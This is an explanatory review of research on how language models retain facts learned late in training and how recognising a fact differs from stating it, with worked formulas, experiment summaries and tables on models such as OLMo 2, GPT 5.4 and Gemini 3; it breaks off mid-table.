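# How well language models retain facts learned late in training, and how recognising a fact differs from stating it after updates

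## How a language model learns facts, and why later training can remove them

A language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to predict the next piece from the text so far. Different facts share many of the same weights instead of having separate entries, as they would in a database. Training adjusts the weights a little after every batch of text, so later batches about football or tax law can disturb or even remove a fact learned from an earlier batch about medicine, even if they never contradict it.

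### What one sentence does to the weights

Suppose a model has to learn a fact from the training sentence "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is Hoibalbali". The sentence comes from *The Future of Facts* by Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), who made up both the disease and the drug.

Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that does come next, and the loss measures how far off the model was:

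loss = −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ]

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. The sum in brackets is the log-probability of the text. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the higher the probability the model gives the text.

Suppose the name Hoibalbali is four tokens long, and before training each token has a probability of 0.01 after the words "A cure for Blue Striped Axzazari is". The whole name then has a probability of one in a hundred million, or a log-probability of about −18.4. After some training, the four probabilities might be 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.02, a log-probability of about −3.9. Despite this large rise, the model may still not name the drug when asked, because a more common word, such as "rest", could have a probability of 0.3 at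 the first position and be chosen instead. Log-probability can therefore detect traces of a fact that a question-and-answer test misses.

Training lowers the loss by adjusting every weight. At each step, it subtracts from each weight the learning rate times the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses and usually varies on a schedule during training. At a higher rate, the model learns a new sentence faster, but the update also does more to disturb the rest of what it has learned.

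A language model learns very little from one pass over one document. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran part of the official training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with about a billion weights, and added thousands of new documents. After a single exposure, the average log-probability per token rose by 0.022 more for these documents than for matched documents held back from training, which made a typical token about 2% more probable. A model normally needs many exposures to a fact before it can state it.

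### The stages of training, and what "late" means in each

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest, covering 4 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 1B. Mid-training follows, on a smaller amount of better-chosen material (50 billion tokens for this model). Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. For OLMo 2 it consisted of supervised fine-tuning (more next-token prediction, now on example requests with good answers), direct preference optimisation (training on pairs of a better and a worse answer) and reinforcement learning (with rewards for answers that a program can check). *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes much the same sequence for the newer OLMo 3, plus a stage for long documents after mid-training. "Fine-tuning" can also mean any further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, and most experiments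 on late facts use this kind.

Mid-training has no settled definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses an intermediate amount of data. The feature that matters more for facts is the learning rate, which drops from its pretraining plateau to almost zero, as *ReMiT* (2026) describes. Loss falls fastest during this drop, so developers put their most valued data at the end, according to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026). Some schedules instead end pretraining at a small rate, so mid-training has to raise it again to learn the new data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that raising it too far harms general abilities even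 when old pretraining data stays in the mix.

A fact's position in training determines how strongly the model first learns it and how much training follows. In OLMo 2's mid-training, the learning rate falls linearly to zero over 23,852 updates. If a sentence about Axzazari appears a quarter of the way through, the model learns it at 75% of the starting rate, and nearly 18,000 updates follow. If the same sentence appears one percent from the end, the model learns it at 1% of the starting rate, and about 240 updates follow. The later sentence is learned more weakly but has less training after it that could remove it, and arithmetic alone isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

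A model that sees a fact near the end of pretraining still has to go through all of mid-training and post-training. A fact seen near the end of mid-training changes the model only slightly, and post-training is the only stage left. Facts taught in fine-tuning also arrive late, but the model can learn them strongly because the developer sets a new learning rate and often repeats the material many times. The next round of fine-tuning may then remove them.

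### Why researchers invent facts

Measuring how long a model retains a fact requires knowing when and how often the fact appeared in its training data. Nobody knows this for real facts. Texts call Paris the capital of France in countless wordings and languages, and most developers do not publish their data. Even when they do, Davidson and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to estimate a model's exposure to any given fact. When Banaei and colleagues worked with real documents, they searched 8.3 tebibytes of training data for shared passages of forty words or more and threw out 156 candidates, but they still could not rule out shorter or heavily reworded copies.

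A model can only have learned an invented fact from the text the experimenter supplied, so there is no need to search for other sources. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated 100,000 imaginary people with a birth date, a university, an employer and so on. Davidson and colleagues used 150 facts, each in ten wordings. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, wrote facts that mostly conflict with common knowledge, such as a metal that melts when it gets cold. Before training on these facts, the model got 4% of their questions right under lenient grading, and 91% when the fact was in its prompt. A score well above 4% without the fact in the prompt therefore has to come from the training.

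A model that has learned only how common each birthplace is will sometimes guess the right one. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, therefore calculate the best loss such a model could reach and count only improvement beyond that as knowledge. They also test each person's details in sentence patterns that the model never saw for that person, so that remembering a particular sentence does not count as knowledge.

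A drawback of testing models on invented facts is that no other text supports them, whereas thousands of related facts support Paris being the capital of France. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *The Reversal Curse* that models may generalise differently about synthetic facts. Results from tests with invented facts probably carry over best to real facts that are new or rare.

### Reciting a fact and using it

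A model can memorise a sentence and still fail to answer a simple question about it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on one biography per person, over hundreds of passes, until the models predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The models answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was highest for birth dates, at 33%, which suggests that the order of details mattered, because the birth date came directly after the name in every biography. The employer came near the end, and the models had associated it with the details before it rather than with the person. When each person had five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

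Current models show a milder form of the same effect. O'Neill and colleagues taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each fact either as one sentence in two fixed formats or through 24 varied examples. They gave each answer a lenient score for containing the fact and a strict score for answering the question. The lenient score was 26 to 28 points above the strict one after training on the repeated sentence, but only 3 to 4 points above it after training on varied examples. Extending the repetition to 192 training steps kept recall high but did not consistently improve results on questions that required applying the fact. Training on varied recall and paraphrase prompts cut the difference between the two scores from 27.4 points to 5.4, even though none of the prompts showed how to apply the fact.

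Rote learning can still be useful, however. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, had a 1.5-billion-weight model memorise 100 invented facts about authors, with a meaningless token in place of the relation. They then fine-tuned it on one of those facts, using one prompt that stated the relation in words. The model reached about 75% accuracy on prompts it had never trained on. This seems to conflict with the results of Allen-Zhu and Li, who tried many fine-tuning settings but could not get their model to answer questions about the biographies it had memorised. Position may explain much of the difference, since the memorised pairs put the subject right beside the answer, much as the biographies did with birth dates. The model's earlier ordinary pretraining must also have helped.

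A model can also fail to state a fact because of the word order it was trained on. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked who composed the piece, the largest version gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When the training sentences and questions put the name first, it gave the right description 50% of the time. In both cases, accuracy was about zero when the question reversed the training order. On reversed questions, the right name had no higher log-probability than a random one. Training on thirty paraphrases of each fact did not help, because all of them kept the original order. The same kind of model easily reverses a fact that is in its prompt, so the failure is not simply one of logic.

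*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the "A is B" shorthand for the reversal curse can mislead. A fair test has to invert the relation as well as swap the names, so that "cures" becomes "is cured by".

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models on most facts in both directions, which should teach that the relation is reversible, and on the remaining facts in one direction only. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy on the missing direction stayed near zero in models including a recent 4-billion-weight one from Google. A modified method, which places a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out before the full sentence, reached 45% on the fictitious celebrities. The gain vanished when the method never blanked out the name that the reversed question asks for.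 The model still appeared to store the forward and reverse versions as separate entries. The theory in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) is consistent with this. In a simplified model, training on forward facts fills one block of a weight matrix and leaves the block for the reverse direction at exactly zero.

Training on both orders reliably fixes reversal failures. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), it made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. Order therefore matters in any study of forgetting. Davidson and colleagues' two sample sentences both put the disease before the drug. A model trained only on those would probably be unable to answer "What does Hoibalbali cure?" even immediately after training. An experimenter who asked only that question a month later would wrongly conclude that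 the model had forgotten the answer, when it had never learned it.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic interference, now better known as catastrophic forgetting. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts their experiment. A small network learned 17 sums that involve a one, such as 1 + 4, until it got all of them right, and then trained only on sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds, its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero. People also forget old pairings when they learn new ones, but gradually. French attributes the difference to the network's single set of shared weights, which also lets it generalise. Some networks relearned the lost material very quickly, an early hint that forgetting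 can mean losing access to material without erasing it, though later work found that this did not always hold.

*CapTrack* (2026) traces this line of research into language models, and *A Deafening Silence* (2026) still calls such forgetting inevitable when these models undergo continued pretraining and fine-tuning. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on new imaginary people, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Replay, the usual remedy, mixes old data into the new. It improved the final result but did not prevent the early drop. Average scores can also hide the damage. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Harmon and colleagues in which overall accuracy stayed stable despite large losses on single examples.

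Suppose a model learns about the drug Hoibalbali near the end of its training. Does it retain what it learned through the training that follows? Models often verify answers more reliably than they generate them, so if the model stops naming the drug when asked, can it still recognise the right answer when someone proposes it? And if doctors replace Hoibalbali with a better drug and the model trains on the news, what happens to the old answer?

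## Generation and verification as two tests of the same fact

The question "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" tests whether a model can generate a fact, and "Is Hoibalbali the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" tests whether it can verify the same fact. A model can pass one test and fail the other. Comparing the scores takes some care, because a model that has learned nothing will almost never name the drug but will get about half of the yes/no questions right.

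### How to score the two abilities

Davidson and colleagues define a score for each ability. They write a fact as a subject x, a relation r and a right answer y*. Generation utility is the average probability that the model gives the right answer to the open question:

U_G = average over all facts of P(answer = y*, given x and r)

Verification needs two measurements, since a model can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Let A be the share of right answers that the model accepts, and R the share of wrong candidates that it rejects. Verification utility weights them by α, the share of wrong candidates among all those that users propose:

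U_V = (1 − α) × A + α × R

With α at 0.5, this is balanced accuracy. At other values a model can score well without knowing anything. If only a tenth of the candidates are wrong, a model that says "yes" every time has A = 1 and R = 0, and scores 0.9. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score that a model would get by always giving the commoner answer:

U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

A positive result means that the model's verdicts beat that strategy.

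They report the generation–verification gap as U_V − U_G, without this correction. With α at 0.5, blind guessing produces a gap of about 0.5, so a large gap alone is not a sign of hidden knowledge. A fairer benchmark is an imaginary model that can state a share k of the facts, verifies all of those correctly and guesses about the rest. Its balanced accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, or (1 + k)/2. A real model must score above that before we can say it recognises facts it cannot state.

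### Settling a dispute about a basketball score

Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4, which OpenAI released in early 2026, on professional basketball games from 2013, with its reasoning effort set to low. It gave the right final score half the time (U_G = 0.50), accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones, each with a margin of error of 5 to 7 points. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 0.84. The imaginary model that states half the scores and guesses the rest would get 0.75, so GPT 5.4 probably recognised some scores that it could not state.

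Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the score of one of these games, and Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it has about an even chance of answering correctly. They could instead ask the model whether each of their scores is correct. It could then accept only Alice's score, only Bob's, both, or neither.

| Alice's score (right) | Bob's score (wrong) | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
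| accepted | rejected | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| rejected | accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| accepted | accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| rejected | rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

Multiplying the rates assumes that the two verdicts are independent, meaning that the model's verdict on Alice's score is unrelated to its verdict on Bob's. That is doubtful, since both concern the same game. Without the assumption, the chance that Alice alone wins could be anywhere from 68% to 80%, and the chance that Bob alone wins anywhere from 0% to 12%. But the two chances rise and fall together, so Alice's lead over Bob is always 68 points (A + R − 1), and asking for a verdict keeps its advantage whether or not the verdicts are independent.

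Whether the verdicts are worth following also depends on how often people are wrong. If half of the proposed scores are wrong, U_V is 0.84 and the corrected utility is 0.84 − 0.50 = +0.34. If a tenth are wrong, U_V is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88 = 0.808, and the corrected utility is 0.808 − 0.90, or about −0.09. In that case, someone who followed GPT 5.4 would be right 81% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who believed every proposed score.

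The model rejects many correct scores. Of 1,000 proposed scores, 900 are correct, and the model rejects 180 of these along with 88 of the 100 errors. A rejected score is therefore still correct about two times in three. Rejection raises the chance of an error from 10% to 33%, which may be reason enough to look the score up. But on these figures, following every verdict without checking helps only if between about 19% and 87% of the proposals are wrong.

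### What makes a verification test easy or hard

The rejection rate R depends heavily on which wrong candidates the model is given. As Davidson and colleagues point out, a model can rule out "Banana" as the French capital far more easily than "London". In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to pick the right summary of a news article. It was right 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were off topic, but 19% when they were subtly wrong. People did well in both cases.

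A second difficulty is that a model may lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a lean towards "no" in English, whereas people in surveys tend to agree with statements. He asked five models about legal texts, first as a neutral choice ("valid" or "void") and then as a yes/no question ("Is this clause valid?"). The yes/no form raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. When he asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", four of the five models again gave more "no" answers than in the neutral form, although "no" now meant that the clause was valid. The models seemed to lean towards the word "no" rather than towards judging the clause void. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and legal texts may be a special case.

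*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly to "yes" and others strongly to "no". The same model can also lean different ways on different tests. In the 2013 basketball test, GPT 5.4 was better at rejecting wrong answers than at accepting right ones. But across all of Davidson and colleagues' tests of share prices, basketball and lottery numbers, it accepted 82% of right answers and rejected 64% of wrong ones.

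Balanced accuracy gives no credit for always accepting or always rejecting, but it can hide a partial bias toward either. A model that accepts 95% of right answers (A) and rejects 55% of wrong ones (R) scores 0.75, the same as a model with 75% on both. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* uses the lower of the two rates for this reason. In their controlled experiments, Davidson and colleagues ask both whether an answer is correct and whether it is incorrect, so a model gains nothing by habitually replying "True". Reporting A and R separately is probably the simplest way to expose such a bias.

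Some researchers test verification with multiple choice instead of true/false questions. This is easier because the model only has to rank the right answer above the other options, while a true/false question requires an absolute standard for what counts as right. Multiple choice also can't show whether a model would accept two rival answers if it saw them separately, which matters once facts change. The options can also give the answer away. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a 4-billion-weight model that learned to pick the right option with high accuracy on several popular benchmarks without seeing the question.

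The effect of reversing the order of a fact can depend on whether a model must generate the answer or choose it from a list. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Twelve of the models were worse at generating an answer when the question reversed the order of the source text ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). With multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that this difficulty, known as the reversal curse, is a failure of recall and that the models hold the association in both directions.

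A simpler explanation, though, is that the options put the name "Oasis" into the prompt, so a model that has learned the fact in only one direction can check where each band first played. Wikipedia's facts also appear elsewhere on the web in either order, unlike the facts about fictitious celebrities used by Berglund and colleagues. The result means that a model can often confirm an answer it could not have produced, which is useful to anyone who already has a candidate in mind, but it is weaker evidence of how the model stores the fact.

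Generation tests have a flaw of their own, which appears when a question has several right answers. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, give the example of naming a noble gas. There are seven, so a model that knows all of them and chooses evenly gives each one a probability of only 14%, whereas a perfect verifier accepts each with a probability near 1. Wording has the same effect. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are equally correct, but a model will rarely use the second when asked for the name of the condition. For an idealised agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong, Rodriguez and colleagues prove the following relation:

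V / (1 − V) = (G / G′) × r

V is the probability that the agent, as verifier, gives to the answer being right. G is the probability that it produces that answer when asked for a right one, and G′ is the probability that it produces it when asked for a wrong one. The factor r compares how readily the agent uses the wording in the two situations, and Rodriguez and colleagues treat it as roughly 1. Suppose "myocardial infarction" has a G of 2% and a G′ of 0.02%. The odds that it is right are then 100 to 1, so V is about 99% even though the agent seldom says it. Questions about basketball scores and invented drugs mostly avoid this gap between G and V, since each has one right answer and few ways to word it. Rodriguez and colleagues present the formula only as an approximation for language models, which are not agents of this kind.

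### Facts, puzzles and taste

Researchers use the phrase "generation–verification gap" for several different things. In problem solving, checking a solution can take much less work than finding it. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had models from Alibaba's Qwen-2 family attempt 288 small sudoku puzzles and then judge their own solutions. The largest, with 72 billion weights, solved 8.8%, and keeping only the solutions it judged best raised this by 17 points. The smaller models gained nothing, apparently because even checking a sudoku takes some reasoning. In matters of taste, a model may prefer a stronger model's writing to its own without being able to match it, but nobody can score writing quality objectively.

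Facts differ from both because they cannot be worked out. A model has to rely on what it has stored, whether it is producing the score of a 2013 basketball game or judging one, so it is not obvious that verification should be easier. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the number of options matters. Verification requires a choice between two words, while generation requires a whole sequence of tokens, each picked from a vocabulary of many thousands, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong.

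In the earlier Hoibalbali example, training made the name two million times more probable, but the model still did not say it. A yes/no question might detect a rise of that size, though the experiments don't show that models verify facts in this way.

Human memory has a similar asymmetry. Psychologists distinguish recall, such as remembering a person's name, from recognition, such as picking the name from a list, and some theories hold that the two rely on partly separate mechanisms. Calderon and colleagues also compare their results to the feeling of knowing, in which people cannot recall an answer but correctly predict that they would recognise it. They describe a similarity in behaviour and do not claim that models remember as people do.

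### Which ability appears first

To see how the gap arises, Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts by fine-tuning all their weights, and tested both abilities throughout the training. They used a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion weights), Qwen 3 (4 and 14 billion), Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion) and Llama 3.2 (3 and 11 billion). All eight were instruction-tuned, meaning their developers had already trained them to answer questions and follow instructions.

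The 150 facts covered politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias, with 25 in each category. Another language model invented the names and wrote ten paraphrases of each fact, or 1,500 sentences, and a second one replaced names that overlapped. The eight models trained only on these sentences and never on the test questions. The team formatted each sentence as a message from a user, because training on bare sentences badly damaged the models' ability to follow instructions, and presenting each sentence as the reply to a question also worked poorly. They used small learning rates, between two and seven millionths, and tuned them separately for each model because settings that suited one often failed on another, even within the same family.

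After every pass through the sentences, the models answered generation and verification questions about each fact, reasoning before they replied. A program marked a generated answer as correct if it contained the invented name, which a model would almost never produce by chance. The team also tested whether the models were overusing the new names. For example, they asked which disease penicillin cures and checked that the reply did not come from the invented facts. Performance on these control questions hardly changed.

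Verification improved before generation in all eight models and in nearly every category of fact. For a time, verification was well above chance while generation was still close to zero. A model that guessed whenever it could not state a fact would score only about 0.5 on verification at that point, so guessing cannot explain this gap. With more training, generation caught up in most models, and it did so sooner in the larger ones. The smallest Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end of training.

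The training loss could fall steadily while the gap between recognising and stating the new facts widened and then closed. This makes sense because the loss averages over every token in the training sentences, whereas the model starts to state a fact only when the right name becomes more probable than the alternatives. A developer who watches only the loss cannot tell whether a model can state the new facts or only recognise them.

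One weakness of the experiment is that its wrong candidates are easy to reject. The team tested rejection by proposing the invented drug as a cure for a real disease, such as malaria, because they reasoned that there is no clear truth about whether an imaginary drug cures a different imaginary disease. But the models had already learned a good deal about malaria, so they could do well on both kinds of question by learning only that strange drugs go with strange diseases. A harder test would propose the cure for one invented disease as the cure for another, which the training sentences never support. Verification clearly came first on the team's questions, but part of its lead may reflect general familiarity with the new names.

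The setting is also a little artificial. The experiment repeated 1,500 clean sentences at a constant learning rate, while mid-training usually covers billions of tokens at a falling rate, though Davidson and colleagues consider the setting representative of mid-training. Ordinary documents repeat facts less often and surround them with more clutter, so the stage at which a model can verify a fact but not generate it might well last longer when it learns from them.

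### Share prices, basketball and lottery numbers

Outside researchers cannot control what the leading commercial models train on, so Davidson and colleagues chose three kinds of real facts that differ in how much people write about them: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, which the press covers heavily; professional basketball scores, which get less attention; and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery, which few people mention after the draw. For each year from 2002 to 2024, they sampled 100 closing values, 50 games and 40 draws. They expected more text about recent events than about old ones because the web has grown.

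The models were the GPT 5.4 family and Google's Gemini 3 family, current in early 2026. The wrong candidates were near misses: index values up to 2% off, basketball scores changed by one to ten points, and lottery draws with two of the five main numbers changed. These errors are not equally hard to spot, so the rejection rates for shares, basketball and the lottery are not directly comparable.

Davidson and colleagues describe three regimes of exposure. With very little coverage, a model can neither state nor verify a fact. With somewhat more, it can verify the fact but not state it, and with plenty it can do both. Older events tended to fall into the first two regimes and recent ones into the last. Share prices reached the last regime earliest, and lottery numbers did not fully reach it in any year. This order matches the one in the controlled experiment and held for both companies' models.

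Other results fit the idea that generation requires more exposure. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if a model can complete it when shown the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without a reasoning step, it could recall 84.6% of the popular encoded facts but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Part of the difference between encoding and recall arises because the recall test is stricter. A model passes the encoding test if it succeeds on either of two prompts, but it passes the recall test only if it answers all four questions about a fact, two of them reversed.

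The frontier evidence is also weaker than the controlled experiment in other ways. The year of an event is only a rough measure of exposure, and it may also be related to when the model saw the text in training. Some verdicts were based on guesses about the prompt rather than on memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro once accepted an old lottery draw on the grounds that statements in such prompts are usually accurate, and another time it treated the numbers as probably a made-up test of hallucination. The GPT models and Gemini 3.1 Pro also sometimes refused to generate an answer, whereas no model ever refused to verify one. A refusal adds nothing to the generation score, so refusals can look like gaps in knowledge.

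Using a second model to check answers is of limited help. Gemini 3 Flash was the better model overall, but when it and GPT 5.4 gave different answers to an open question and one of them was right, GPT 5.4 was the right one in about 15% of cases. Their mistakes also overlapped. On share prices, both models accepted the same false value 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

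### Smaller models and more reasoning

Companies often make a small model by distillation, which trains it to imitate a larger one. Davidson and colleagues compared three sizes in each family and also raised the reasoning effort from low to medium. The table gives averages over the share, basketball and lottery questions. Columns with arrows show the change from low to medium effort, and the others are for low effort. The last column is (1 + U_G)/2, the balanced accuracy of the imaginary model that knows what it can state and guesses the rest.

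| Model | Generation | Accepts right | Rejects wrong | Balanced accuracy | Expected with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.30 | 0.71 → 0.91 | 0.54 → 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0.00 | 0.49 → 0.69 | 0.29 → 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.82 → 0.86 | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
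| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.35 | 0.78 → 0.63 | 0.56 → 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that distillation widens the gap. The raw difference between verification and generation scores does grow, from 0.28 to 0.39 in the GPT family and from 0.18 to about 0.32 in the Gemini family. But the last two columns are almost identical for every model except Nano, which did worse than guessing. On average, these models verified about as well as they would have if they had recognised only the facts they could state and guessed on the rest. The gap widens in smaller models mostly because they guess more often, and guessing earns half marks on verification and nothing on generation.

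The gap may still be real in frontier models. GPT 5.4 beat the guessing benchmark by nine points on basketball games from 2013. Its overall average hides this lead because it only matches the benchmark, which means GPT 5.4 must have scored below the benchmark on other questions. Those were probably the lottery draws, since GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same altered draw 40% of the time. The evidence for a gap in frontier models therefore comes from facts with moderate coverage, and the averages alone do not support it.

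More reasoning changed generation results by no more than a hundredth. It made the GPT models more likely to accept candidate answers, whether right or wrong. Mini accepted right answers 20 points more often and rejected wrong ones 11 points less often. The larger Gemini models changed little, while Flash Lite lost its bias towards "yes" but also became less accurate.

Davidson and colleagues compared some reasoning with more of it, so their results don't show whether reasoning helps models remember at all. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared models with reasoning switched off and on, and found that it clearly improved the recall of simple facts. In one experiment, they replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeatedly. Accuracy was still higher than without reasoning, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions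 and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another, so the extra computation must help even when the text has no content. The rest of the benefit came mainly from related facts that the model recalled on the way to the answer. If those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be false.

Calderon and colleagues likewise found that reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models with built-in reasoning had encoded but could not recall directly. The two sets of results are compatible if most of the benefit comes early. With the repeated filler, Gekhman and colleagues saw gains on one set of questions up to about 2,000 tokens and a decline after that. Basketball scores and lottery numbers may also be especially hard to recall through reasoning, because few related facts lead to them. Models may be able to recover more facts if they reason differently. According to *Improving Parametric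 Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models do not by default reason in the way that best helps them recall facts, and reinforcement learning can improve how they reason for this purpose.

### Studies that found no gap, or the reverse

Song and colleagues tested whether models answer factual questions more accurately when they filter their own answers, and found almost no improvement. Each model gave 128 answers to each of 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a standard set of trivia-style questions, and then scored each answer for correctness. Song and colleagues defined the gap between generation and verification as the rise in accuracy from keeping only the high-scoring answers. For the Qwen-2 models, this gap was below one percentage point at every size. The 72-billion-weight model, for instance, answered 41.5% of the questions correctly, and filtering added at most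 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned a fact in training or did not, so verification adds little.

Davidson and colleagues reply that the models had probably seen these facts often enough for both abilities to converge. This is only partly convincing, because a model that gets 41.5% right has not mastered most of the questions, and the version with 1.5 billion weights got only 14% right and gained no more from filtering. Their explanation works if the model knows the answer to nearly every question either well or not at all, which nobody has shown.

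A better explanation is that the wrong candidates come from different sources. A person proposes the wrong answer in the Alice and Bob case, whereas the model itself produces it in Song and colleagues' test. The model therefore already rates that answer as plausible, and the faulty memory that produced it may well lead the model to approve it. A model might therefore be good at catching other people's factual errors but poor at catching its own. Song and colleagues' scoring method may also have contributed. They used models without instruction tuning and read off the probability of the word "Correct", which they found unreliable on mathematics problems for small and some medium-sized models. Davidson and colleagues define a version of their own score for a model that judges its own answers, but they leave the test of filtering repeated answers to later work.

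West and colleagues seem to contradict the gap more directly, arguing that models generate better than they understand. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets, both at writing a response and at choosing the right one from a set of candidates. On 10 of the datasets, at least one model beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing, and on seven of those, both models did.

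Davidson and colleagues answer that these tasks differ from recalling a fact, and the reply is stronger here. The datasets cover dialogue, summaries, reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and logical inference, and many of them give the model the relevant text. The claim also compares models with people, so it could hold even if a model verifies better than it generates, as long as people verify better still. A writing task such as summarising accepts any adequate response, while the corresponding task of choosing a response accepts only one. For a basketball score, generation requires the one right answer, while verification requires only a yes or no.

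## How long facts learned late in training last

A model learns late material more weakly because the learning rate has fallen, but less training follows that could remove it. The material is also more recent when researchers test the finished model. These three conditions always occur together in a finished model, so a single test cannot show which of them matters.

Researchers can separate the conditions by testing the model repeatedly during training. For example, soon after the model is trained on an early passage, that passage is as recent as a late passage will be at the end of training, but the learning rate is still high and most of the training remains.

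### Inserting documents by coin flip

The most careful measurements of this kind come from Banaei and colleagues, who re-ran OLMo 2 1B's mid-training stage with extra documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. They sorted candidate documents into 7,814 pairs, matched by source, length and how well the model predicted them before the stage began, and randomly chose one from each pair to include in the training data. The chosen documents replaced ordinary text at known positions and made up 0.135% of all tokens.

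The Allen Institute had already published a model from the same stage, with the same data in the same order. It serves as a twin that never saw the inserted documents. For each document d, the team compared the average log-probability per token, L, in the two models:

gain(d) = L(d) in the model with insertions − L(d) in the twin

They then subtracted the held-out partner's gain from the inserted document's gain and averaged the result over all pairs. Even papers that neither model had seen gained 0.042 nats per token, probably because the new model had read so many other papers. (A nat is the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms, and a gain of 0.01 nats makes a token about 1% more probable.) Inserting a particular paper once added only another 0.023 nats per token, so the subtraction removed most of the inserted papers' gain.

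The results on timing come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. The team scored these pairs at 24 checkpoints, copies of the model saved about every 1,000 updates (2.1 billion tokens).

### Why the finished model seems to have forgotten nothing

A document's effect on the finished model depends little on when it was inserted. Over the first 90% of the stage, inserting a document 1,000 updates later raised that effect by only 0.00036 nats per token. From this result alone, one would conclude that the model retains what it learns from a single exposure over tens of billions of further tokens.

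At checkpoints before a document is added to training, its effect is within 0.0011 nats of zero. The effect jumps to a peak once the document is added, then starts to decline. From then on both models train on the same text, so the later updates must be weakening the document's effect.

| Document inserted | Average learning rate at insertion, as a share of the starting rate | Peak effect (nats per token) | Share of peak kept | Effect at the end |
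|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | about 91% | 0.0843 | 21% | about 0.018 |
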